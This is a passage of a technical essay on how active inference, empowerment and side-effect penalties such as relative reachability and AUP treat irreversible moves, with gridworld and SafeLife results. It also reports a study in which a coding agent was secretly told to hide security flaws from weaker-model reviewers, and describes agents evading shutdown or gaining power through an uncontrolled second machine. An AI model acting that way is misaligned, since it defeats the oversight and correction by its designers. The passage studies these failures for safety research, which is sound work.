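With a preference of 10⁻⁶ and a discount of 0.99, the penalty is 13.8 nats per step and about 1,382 in total. Dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the per-step penalty by 100, so the total equals that of 100 undiscounted steps. The formula also applies to an absorbing state that the agent likes. At the same discount, the total penalty is 51 nats for the vault, which has a preference of 0.6, and 230 for staying in the rooms. Both totals are ten times the ten-step figures, so their ratio is the same.

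The equation also works in reverse, so choosing a terminal cost also sets the agent's preference for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried three costs with an agent that chooses its actions partly at random. An "inverse temperature" sets how consistently the agent takes the action with the lowest expected free energy.

| Terminal cost (nats) | Implied preference for death | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
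| 0 | 1 | At inverse temperatures up to about 2.5, rates near-starvation above full energy; at low ones, acts almost at random however hungry it is |
| 100 | 0.37 | Rates full energy above near-starvation; varies its actions when well fed and less when hungry |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Acts almost deterministically below about 10 to 15 units of energy; lives much longer but uses much less of the grid |

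Mylonas and Moreno-Bote take an implied preference of 1 to mean that death is as attractive as any other state. The preferences in the table therefore can't all be probabilities that sum to 1, and are best read as weights relative to a living state.

When the penalty for death is 0, the agent does better by starving, probably because staying alive carries a continuing penalty in this model. Each step adds ambiguity wherever the agent can't tell whether a food source is full, and death stops this at no penalty. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which actions are best, but it can if the rewards stop at death, because a constant penalty for each step alive then favors dying.

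The highest setting makes the agent cautious because it heavily penalizes even a small chance of death. A one-in-a-thousand chance adds about 1.4 nats when the terminal cost is 1,382 and only 0.1 when it is 100. For comparison, a food source that the agent can't read adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity to a step.

The three settings made almost no difference to an agent with a high inverse temperature. Such an agent always takes the best action, so only the ranking of actions matters. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that the terminal cost adds nearly the same amount to every action.

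Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that only 1,382 is consistent with the preference of 10⁻⁶ that the same model uses elsewhere. They still used 100 for their main experiments because the agent both survives and explores at that setting. How strongly the agent avoids death therefore depends partly on a choice they made after seeing how it behaved.

### Strong preferences forbid or invite

A near-zero preference can deter an agent from a trap more strongly than empowerment does. The agent that maximised one-step empowerment accepted a 50% chance of ending up in the vault to reach a garden of 256 connected plots. Empowerment can't fall below zero, so losing all control forever can lower it by no more than its current value.

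Expected free energy has no such limit. Suppose an active inference agent's preference for the vault is a million times lower than its preference for a room, with a discount of 0.99 and recursive planning as above. Each step in the vault then adds 13.8 nats more expected free energy than a step in a room. To make an even chance worthwhile, a step in the garden would have to lower expected free energy by about as much, so the preference for each garden plot would have to be about a million times higher than for a room. The number of plots has no effect on this figure. If the designer lowers the preference for the vault further, the preference for each plot has to rise by the same factor.

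If the agent gives the vault a preference of exactly zero, it will refuse any plan with the slightest chance of ending there. But if every plan carries some such chance, they all receive an infinite penalty, and the agent can no longer tell a safe plan from a reckless one.

The same arithmetic leads the agent to enter a trap that it prefers. With a preference of 0.99 for the vault and 0.0025 for each room, a step costs 0.01 nats inside and 5.99 outside, so the agent would accept a long detour through unpleasant places to lock itself in. If the preference is a mistake, for instance because the designer confused the vault with a charging station, the agent will act on it just the same and won't be able to come back when someone notices. An agent that maximised empowerment over a long horizon would stay outside whether or not entering was right.

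### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

The shape of the preference distribution also affects behaviour. Torresan and colleagues compared hard preferences, which favour one state, with soft preferences, which favour several. They tested each with and without "goal shaping", which sets separate preferences for each time step, and trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes. The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. Six of the 256 possible four-move sequences reach the goal.

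Agents with hard, shaped preferences did best, with all ten reaching the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped preferences, some agents still failed in several later episodes. Without shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, after which at least 60 percent of agents reached the goal in most episodes. Among these unshaped agents, those with soft preferences did slightly better, spending 15 percent of their time at the goal, against 14.2 percent for those with hard preferences. The maximum possible was 20 percent, because the goal is four moves from the start and each episode has five steps.

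Shaping led those agents to learn less about the rest of the grid. The agents without it eventually found all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that they might cope better if something blocked one of the routes.

The unshaped agents also made an error that would be more serious near an absorbing state. They sometimes gave low risk to plans that did not lead to the goal, because they had rarely tried those plans and didn't know where they led. A vague prediction can be closer to a hard preference, and so carry less risk, than a confident prediction of the wrong state. For example, if an agent in the nine-cell grid has a preference of 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each other cell, a plan that it knows will end in a wrong cell has a risk of 4.61 nats. A plan that it thinks is equally likely to end in any of the nine cells has a risk of 1.91 nats.

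Torresan and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it pushes agents to try unfamiliar plans and learn where they lead. Another part of their agents' scoring partly offsets the error by penalising plans with vague predictions. But their agents returned to the start after every episode, so a bad plan could spoil one episode at most. An agent that cannot restart could prefer an unfamiliar one-way door to a room it knows is mediocre, and would learn what was behind the door too late to use the knowledge. Soft preferences reduce the error, as Torresan and colleagues note, because they lower the penalty for confidently predicting a state that is only second best.

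Shaping can also control when an agent makes an irreversible move. With a constant preference of 0.6 for the vault, the agent enters at the first opportunity. If the designer wants nine steps of work in the rooms first, the preferences can be set to 0.24 for each room and 0.04 for the vault during those steps, then to 0.1 and 0.6 for the tenth. The total penalty is now 29.5 nats for entering at once and 13.4 for entering at the last step, so the agent waits.

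### Scoring only the final step

All these totals add up the penalties from every step. If the agent scores only the end of its plan, as in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, the threshold of 1/5 still holds for the vault, because an agent that enters at any point will be there at the end. But the score no longer depends on how long the agent has been inside. With a preference of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51 nats whether the agent enters at the first of ten steps or the tenth. The agent therefore has no reason to wait, even if it could do useful work in the meantime.

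This formulation also shrinks the penalty for a bad absorbing state. If death has a preference of 10⁻⁶, its penalty is 13.8 nats instead of 1,382, because the agent counts only one step of being dead. The change matters most if the agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G). In the vault example, when only the last step counts, a plan that enters at once is 6 times as likely as a plan that stays in the rooms. When all ten steps count, it is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, times as likely. Permanence entered the calculation only through the repeated penalty, which scoring a single step removes.

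*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) proposes another way to avoid summing expected free energy over long plans. The agent includes the long-term value of a state in its preference distribution and then computes expected free energy only once. In the example with the antechamber and the pit, the antechamber would get a low preference because of where it leads, so the agent could stay out without planning two steps ahead. The preferences would then combine what the agent wants with its estimate of what follows, and an error in that estimate would look like a preference for the antechamber.

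### Who writes the preferences

If an agent judges irreversible moves only by its preferences, it handles them only as well as the preferences it was given allow. Torresan and colleagues largely concede this, saying that specifying a preference distribution effectively amounts to designing a reward function and that minimising free energy does not by itself give an agent goals. Cooper and Velasquez use rewards directly in their tasks because critics had identified preference calibration as a source of hidden tuning in earlier active inference work.

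One reply is that empowerment also depends on its designer, who decides what the agent can sense, how far it looks ahead and what counts as a separate state. These decisions determine which losses the agent will detect, but they look like technical details. A preference of 0.6 for a locked vault is at least explicit, so a colleague can question it.

The reply works for a world with five states. In a larger one, nobody can write down a preference for everything, so it matters how the agent treats whatever is left out. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) lets designers state preferences for only some variables. It treats having no preference about a variable as "liking whatever we predict will happen". If the designer states where a robot should be and doesn't mention the vase, a plan that breaks the vase adds no risk. The damage is permanent, but that makes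 no difference because the broken vase adds no risk at any later step either.

The effect of preferences also depends on how finely the designer divides the world. With a preference of 0.05 for the vault and 0.2375 for each room, an agent that takes the plan with the lowest expected free energy stays out of the vault. If the designer then divides each room into ten tiles and splits the room's preference equally among them, each tile gets 0.02375. This is less than the vault's 0.05, so the agent enters the vault and locks itself in. The designer still likes each room nearly five times as much as the vault and has changed only the map. The vault preference above which the agent enters was 1/5 because the map had five states. With forty tiles and a vault, it is 1/41.

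Perhaps nobody needs to specify the agent's preferences. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that a separately specified preference distribution is "not a deep feature of active inference". In one version of the theory, the agent prefers what its own model of the world predicts, averaged over the actions the agent might take. An animal that has survived so far would expect its body temperature to stay normal, and would therefore act to keep it normal.

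But absorbing states collect probability in such a model, because random moves can enter them but not leave. Suppose the agent in room A averages over its possible moves as if it chose each at random. After one step, the vault and the four rooms each have a probability of 0.2. After two steps, the vault has 0.24 and each room 0.19, and after ten, the vault has about 0.50 and each room about 0.13. An agent that took these figures as its preferences would lock itself in immediately, though nobody decided that it should prefer the vault. It would stay out if it averaged over the habits of an agent that avoids the vault, but the model would then need a source for those habits.

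## Side-effect measures: irreversible moves judged against a baseline

A third approach leaves the agent's task as it is and adds a penalty for what the agent changes while doing it. If a robot breaks a vase in its path that the designer forgot to mention, the breakage is a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not require and that someone may mind. Side-effect measures try to penalize such changes without a list of everything the robot should leave alone.

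Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

These side-effect measures use a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid it however large the reward. With a suitable penalty weight β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

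*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the side-effects problem, listed the choice of baseline as a challenge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses the baseline to measure an agent's impact rather than its performance. The baseline therefore need not be a good outcome. If a house would have burned down anyway, the fire is part of the baseline and adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

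### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes that people or natural processes make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer who eats it at the end of the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent can lower its penalty by taking the sushi away, a fault called interference.

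The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Suppose a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the task rewards the agent for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an agent that saves it deviates from the baseline at every later step. After collecting the reward, the agent can end this deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

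*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Saving the vase incurs a penalty once, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline contains an intact vase, so putting it back on the belt would incur a new penalty.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model to simulate doing nothing for several more steps, once after the action and once after inaction, and compares the results.

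*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which rollouts still fail to prevent a side effect. An agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout penalises opening the door, whether or not the agent closes it later. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the inaction baseline, which runs from the start, the vase stays intact, so the agent closes the door.

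Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, so a baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes some that designers want. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise that starts the baseline at the beginning of a short window. The agent would then clean up after its recent actions but leave older changes alone, because other people may have made plans that depend on them.

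Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "keep following the road" as a better default, but they concede that such defaults are hard to define independently of the task.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

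The choice of d is separate from the choice of baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is a discount no greater than 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one that is a thousand steps away has 0.00004. Discounting therefore treats a loss that takes very long to reverse almost like a permanent one. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

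The most direct penalty is the unreachability of the baseline state, 1 − R(s; s′). It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If a task required one irreversible action, such as breaking an egg, this penalty would give the agent no reason to avoid further irreversible damage.

Relative reachability fixes this by considering every state in the world:

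d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

For each state s, relative reachability compares how reachable s is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state. It counts only losses and averages them over all |S| states. If a state is three steps from the baseline but five from the current state, the loss is 0.97 − 0.95, or about 0.02. If the agent can no longer reach it at all, the loss is 0.97.

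In the world of four rooms, a vault and an eight-plot garden, suppose γ = 1 and the agent stays in the rooms by default. Moving between rooms incurs no penalty. Going through the one-way door to the garden makes 5 of the 13 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.38, and entering the vault makes 12 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.92. A one-step empowerment maximiser went into the garden because it had more choices there. Relative reachability does not reward access to those eight plots, because the agent could already reach them from the rooms.

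Attainable utility preservation (AUP) considers goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues assume that the designer may have specified the wrong reward and will correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right reward requires. Since nobody knows the right reward yet, the agent should preserve its ability to pursue many different ones.

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

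Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent uses the auxiliary goals only to measure how much an action changes its abilities. Scale(s) is usually Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Dividing by Scale(s) keeps the penalty the same when all auxiliary rewards are multiplied by ten.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility preservation (AUP) that has one auxiliary goal per state, which is to reach that state. The main remaining difference is that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because it takes the absolute value of the change.

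### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Both penalties began as intuitive definitions. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure by assuming that the agent will have to do another, unknown task in the same world after its current one. If the agent breaks the vase now, it cannot do a later task that requires putting flowers in it.

Each future task i is to reach some goal state, and it is worth γⁿ if that state is n steps away. When the current task ends in state s, the agent receives a bonus of

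β Σᵢ F(i) γ^nᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of task i and nᵢ(s) is the distance from s to its goal. Before then, each step adds 1 − γ times this amount, because the authors treat 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at that step.

On its own, this bonus encourages interference. A customer who eats the sushi rules out every future task involving sushi, so the agent benefits from taking the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues also show this in a world with only two states, where the first changes irreversibly into the second by default but the agent can prevent the change. The agent prevents it if F(first) > (1 − γ) F(second). With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless tasks in the second state are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks in the first.

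Their fix adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far and now starts toward the same goal. The real agent earns the bonus only when both have arrived, so the task is worth γ^max(n, n′), where n and n′ are the real and reference agents' distances from the goal. If the default course of events makes a task impossible, n′ is infinite and the task is worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to keep it possible.

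They prove that in a deterministic world no policy earns a larger total bonus than doing nothing, so the bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere. They also show that in such a world the repaired bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent's loss on a task is γ^n′ − γ^max(n, n′), which equals max(γ^n′ − γⁿ, 0), the term inside the relative reachability sum. They left extending the interference result to worlds with chance events for later work.

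### The gridworld tests

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these measures on small grids, each designed to expose a particular fault. Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi belt, the vase belt and a puzzle called Box, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach its goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. The longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. Strictly speaking, both routes are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back.

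Agents were trained with every combination of baseline and measure. On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility led to interference under the starting-state baseline but not under the other two. The unreachability penalty led to no interference under any of the three. Under the starting-state baseline, this was only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was constant and had no influence.

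On the vase belt, agents with most of the penalties put the vase back when the inaction baseline was used. The agent with relative reachability at γ = 1 did not, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset. The unreachability penalty failed the Box test with every baseline, since both routes incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed Box with every baseline, and with the stepwise baseline they passed all three tests.

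In Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests, the agent had to solve a similar crate puzzle (Options), avoid bumping into a pacing human (Damage), save a vase without then putting it back (Offset), and avoid blocking a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). A fifth test involved an off-switch. The agents had 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. The table shows which agents passed.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Offset | Interference |
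|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The agents' failures match their baselines. Those with an inaction baseline put the vase back, and the one with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do as well as AUP if it used the same baseline as AUP and the absolute value, so the table is mainly evidence about the choice of baseline and the use of the absolute value.

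The future-task agents faced the sushi belt, Box, a vase in the agent's path, and a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which boxes block the way to coins. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state lost that reward whatever it did, and it wedged all the boxes in both the two-box and three-box puzzles. An exact version of the future-task agent wedged none in the two-box puzzle but ran out of memory on the three-box one. A version that estimated the bonus with a neural network wedged an average of 0.53 boxes in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box one.

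All of these tests check for faults the researchers already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues say there may be other bad incentives they have not considered, and they regard passing the tests as a bare minimum.

### SafeLife

Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is feasible for a grid with dozens of states but not for larger worlds. SafeLife, a test suite based on John Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states. Its cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) states that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could handle large, changing worlds.

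*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the green patterns nearby did not affect its reward. The side-effect score was the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the one that would have developed without the agent.

The experiment used a single auxiliary goal unrelated to green cells. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to obtain this reward before training on the real task with the AUP penalty.

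| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | AUP's reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks where nothing appears at random. This is not surprising, because in those tasks the penalty is nearly the same as the side-effect score. But the agent earned less reward, and when new cells appeared at random it usually wandered about and earned nothing.

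AUP allows more freedom because it gives only small penalties to moves that are easy to reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, its best achievable value differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for any reward between 0 and 1. With their discount of 0.97, this bound is 1 for a move that takes one step to reverse and 8.8 for one that takes ten, compared with a limit of about 33 for an irreversible move.

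The benefit varied between runs. In separate experiments on the easiest task, AUP's default settings left just over half of the side effects and earned 98 percent of the reward. The results also depended on which levels the program generated.

### Setting the penalty weight

A designer still has to choose the penalty weight λ. In the 2019 gridworlds, agents with λ above 1 never went to the goal. Reaching it ended the episode, and the agent could then pursue no auxiliary goal, so the penalty equalled the scale and the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough.

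Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel object that this relies on a range of weights where the agent is both useful and safe. That range may be narrow or nonexistent, and designers may not notice that they have left it if the harm appears only much later.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed weight with one that changes during use. Their method keeps AUP's absolute differences from a baseline action but allows any scores in place of the Q-values, such as ratings from other AI models. After each action, it updates the weight by

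λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, α is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, an action with harm 1 raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. The average harm provably approaches α or less over time, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that every other action differs from it in at least one score.

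One study compared its adjustable-weight method with fixed-weight attainable utility preservation (AUP) on a grid where an agent crosses cells inhabited by eight species, plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. The adjustable-weight agent earned a reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed-weight agent, with about the same share of harmful steps (22.9 percent and 22.5 percent). In a 70-step winter trial, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps and visited 19 cells, while the adjustable-weight agent visited 36.

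They also tested the method on 300 real software bugs. Half the time, they secretly told a coding agent to hide a security flaw in its most thorough fix. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, and the baseline was a minimal fix. With a target of 5 percent, the method chose a flawed fix 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for an agent that always chose the most thorough fix. The method solved 14.3 percent of the bugs, compared with 29.0 percent for that agent and 12.0 percent for one that always chose the minimal fix.

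The guarantee is weaker than it looks for irreversible harm. A 5 percent target allows about 50 harmful actions in 1,000, and the weight rises only after harm has occurred, which is too late if one of those actions destroys something permanently. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method does not suit extremely rare catastrophes.

Much other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on language-model agents has mostly studied side effects at the evaluation stage. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, tests whether such agents will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their task does not mention.

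### Two vases

The three approaches assign different values to the same damage. The following comparison is the author's own calculation. An agent can move freely among N positions in a world with two vases, and it can permanently break either vase. Everything else is reversible, and nothing happens by chance. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 4N states. The agent can reach all of them at first, 2N after breaking one vase, and N after breaking both.

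| Measure | After one vase | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited-horizon empowerment | Down 1 bit | Down 2 bits |
| Relative reachability (γ = 1, inaction baseline) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Expected free energy, no preference about vases | 0 | 0 |
| Expected free energy, preference of 0.9 for each vase being whole | 2.20 nats more per step | 4.39 nats more per step |

Empowerment falls by the same amount for each broken vase because it is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The relative reachability penalty is a share of all states, so it can never exceed 1, and each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before. With ten vases, the last adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine would have little reason to spare it. The expected free energy depends on the preferences the designer sets. If the preference for a whole vase were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the agent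 would break both vases deliberately.

AUP's penalty depends on the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are two goals, each of which gives one unit of reward per step while its own vase is whole, and γ is just below 1. Breaking the first vase removes nearly half of the agent's total ability to achieve these goals, so the scaled penalty is about 1/2. Breaking the second removes nearly all of the remaining ability, so the penalty is about 1. AUP therefore penalizes the second break more than the first, while relative reachability penalizes it less, although both breaks do the same damage.

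In this world, empowerment and relative reachability still rank all outcomes in the same order. If waiting changes nothing, the baseline is the starting state, and the agent can never reach more states than it could from there (the monotonicity result for unlimited-horizon empowerment). Both measures then depend only on how many states the agent can still reach.

Relative reachability and a penalty on lost empowerment can give different results when the world changes by itself. Suppose a third vase is on a conveyor belt and will break unless the agent saves it. The agent saves it but breaks the first vase. It can now reach as many states as if it had done nothing, so its empowerment equals the baseline's. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4, because 2N of the 8N states were reachable in the baseline and are not reachable now. Krakovna and colleagues use a similar example, with sushi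 and a vase, to explain why a penalty on lost empowerment would fail to penalize some side effects.

### Gains as well as losses

The third vase also shows why the sign of a change matters. An empowerment maximiser with a long horizon will save the vase, because a whole vase gives the agent one more bit of empowerment than a broken one. Relative reachability neither rewards nor penalises saving it. AUP with an auxiliary goal about that vase penalises saving it, because the agent becomes better able to pursue the goal than if it had done nothing. The AUP agent therefore lets the vase fall unless its task gives it enough reason to step in.

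Penalising gains in ability as well as losses seems perverse for a vase but more sensible for power. An agent that acquires money, machines or influence becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. An empowerment maximiser would seek such gains, and a penalty on losses alone would permit them. Turner and colleagues add that designers must remain able to correct the agent, and that an agent that evades shutdown also keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. An earlier proposal was to limit side effects by minimising empowerment, on the theory that an agent with more control tends to cause larger ones. Turner and colleagues reject it because empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

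Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can prevent an agent from making desirable changes. Naiff and Goel also describe a loophole. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can avoid the penalty by building a second machine that it does not control and letting that machine gain power. Penalties on losses do not have this loophole, but a sufficiently powerful agent could make enormous changes with little penalty because it could still reach most states afterwards.

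### Choosing the auxiliary goals

The auxiliary goals determine what the agent protects, but Turner and colleagues argue that even random goals work, because different goals depend on many of the same things. A broken machine, for example, hampers every goal that needs it. Choosing the goals therefore need not be as hard as writing a complete reward function. About five random goals were enough in their crate puzzle, and one was enough in SafeLife.

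The SafeLife results also give some reason for caution. The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. When they replaced the learned auxiliary goal with a random projection of the image, side effects fell by almost half in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the others. They suspect that goals are strongly correlated in such worlds, but they don't settle why one goal works so well.

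Relative reachability needs no list of goals but depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose there is one vase, and the agent can rearrange its shards at will into any of 100 arrangements. If each arrangement counts as a separate state, the vase is whole in only 1/101 of the states. The penalty for breaking it is then 1/101, and empowerment falls by 0.014 bits. If all the arrangements counted as one state, the penalty would be 1/2 and empowerment would fall by 1 bit. AUP would count the full loss either way if one of its goals were keeping the vase whole.

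Naiff and Goel conclude that no measure can avoid the question of what people care about. In their example, an AI finds that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, this would count as a far larger change than killing every human. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback how much weight to give each state. That would make the penalty more accurate but bring back part of the work of specifying preferences. The penalty would also still be tied to the agent's own options, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) distinguishes protecting those from protecting someone else's.

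### An AUP penalty for an active inference agent

A designer could combine AUP with active inference by using alternative preference distributions as the auxiliary goals. The construction below is the author's own. Let P₁ to Pₖ be the alternative preferences, and let Gᵢ(s, a) be the lowest total expected free energy the agent could achieve under Pᵢ after taking action a in state s. At each step, the agent adds to its ordinary expected free energy

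(λ/k) Σᵢ |Gᵢ(s, a) − Gᵢ(s, ∅)|

In a deterministic world that the agent fully observes, Gᵢ is the negative of the best total reward when the reward is ln Pᵢ. The sum is then AUP's penalty without the scale, so the argument for AUP also applies to it.

In the example with four rooms and a vault, suppose the agent has a preference of 0.6 for the vault and 0.1 for each room, with a discount of 0.9. Without a penalty, the agent in room A enters the vault because its total is 17.9 nats lower inside (5.1) than outside (23.0). The penalty uses four alternative preferences, each giving 0.96 to a different room and 0.01 to every other state. Entering the vault changes the four values of Gᵢ by 42.2 nats on average, while moving to another room changes them by 2.3. The agent therefore stays out if λ is above 17.9/42.2, or about 0.42.

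If the designer had mistakenly given the vault a preference of 0.99 and each room 0.0025, λ would have to exceed about 1.42. The penalty therefore guards against a mistaken preference, but a stronger mistake requires a larger λ.

Active inference agents often act to gain information, which makes them better at pursuing most goals. A measure that penalises the absolute change in this ability would penalise this improvement, so the agent might avoid gathering information. Penalising only losses would solve this problem but would also let the agent gain power without penalty.

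This combination appears to be untested. In 2020, Turner and colleagues listed partially observable worlds among the settings where nobody had yet evaluated AUP. The nearest work is theoretical: Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that have only beliefs about the state of the world. The penalty is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where b and b′ are the agent's beliefs before and after the action, and each uᵢ scores states from 0 to 1. Suppose the only score is 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one. An action that lowers the agent's confidence that the vase is whole from 90 to 50 percent then incurs a penalty of 0.4. These functions score states directly, so they register lost abilities only if the designer writes them to do so.

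In Nayebi's single-step model, inaction leaves the state unchanged. In a world that changes by itself, this would work like a starting-state baseline over one step, and the agent would be penalized for changes it did not cause. The penalty also ranks above the task reward, with weights chosen so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. This removes the need to balance impact against usefulness, but it also removes the flexibility Krakovna and colleagues wanted, which would let an agent break eggs to make an omelette. If one of the scores counted whole eggs, the agent would not break any, even if the task required it.

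## Whether recursive planning keeps options open

Side-effect measures protect options by adding a penalty to the agent's objective. In an active inference agent, planning further ahead can partly replace this penalty, because the agent can foresee what it would lose by making an irreversible move. Deeper planning leads the agent to delay a final choice while it can still learn something relevant, and to avoid a trap when there is a better outcome within its planning horizon. But it gives the agent no reason to keep an option that it doesn't expect to use.

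### Fixed plans and branching plans

Standard active inference scores each sequence of actions as a whole. A traveller who planned this way could consider "read the timetable, then take the train" and "read the timetable, then take the bus", but not "read the timetable, then take whichever leaves first".

Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme of Friston and colleagues, removes this restriction. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated player has beliefs about beliefs, their own or someone else's. Let b be the agent's current belief about the state of the world, a an action, o an observation that may follow, and b_o the belief the agent would hold after making that observation. The expected free energy of the action is then

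G(b, a) = risk + ambiguity + E_o[ Σ Q(a′ | b_o) G(b_o, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next actions a′, and Q(a′ | b_o) is the probability that the agent would take a′ if it held the belief b_o. The agent computes this in five steps:

1. It predicts which states the action could lead to, and scores their risk and ambiguity.
2. It imagines each observation it might then make, with its probability.
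3. For each observation, it updates its beliefs as if it had really made it.
4. It scores every next action under the updated beliefs and works out which it would probably choose.
5. It averages these later scores over the next actions and the observations, and adds the result to the score from the first step.

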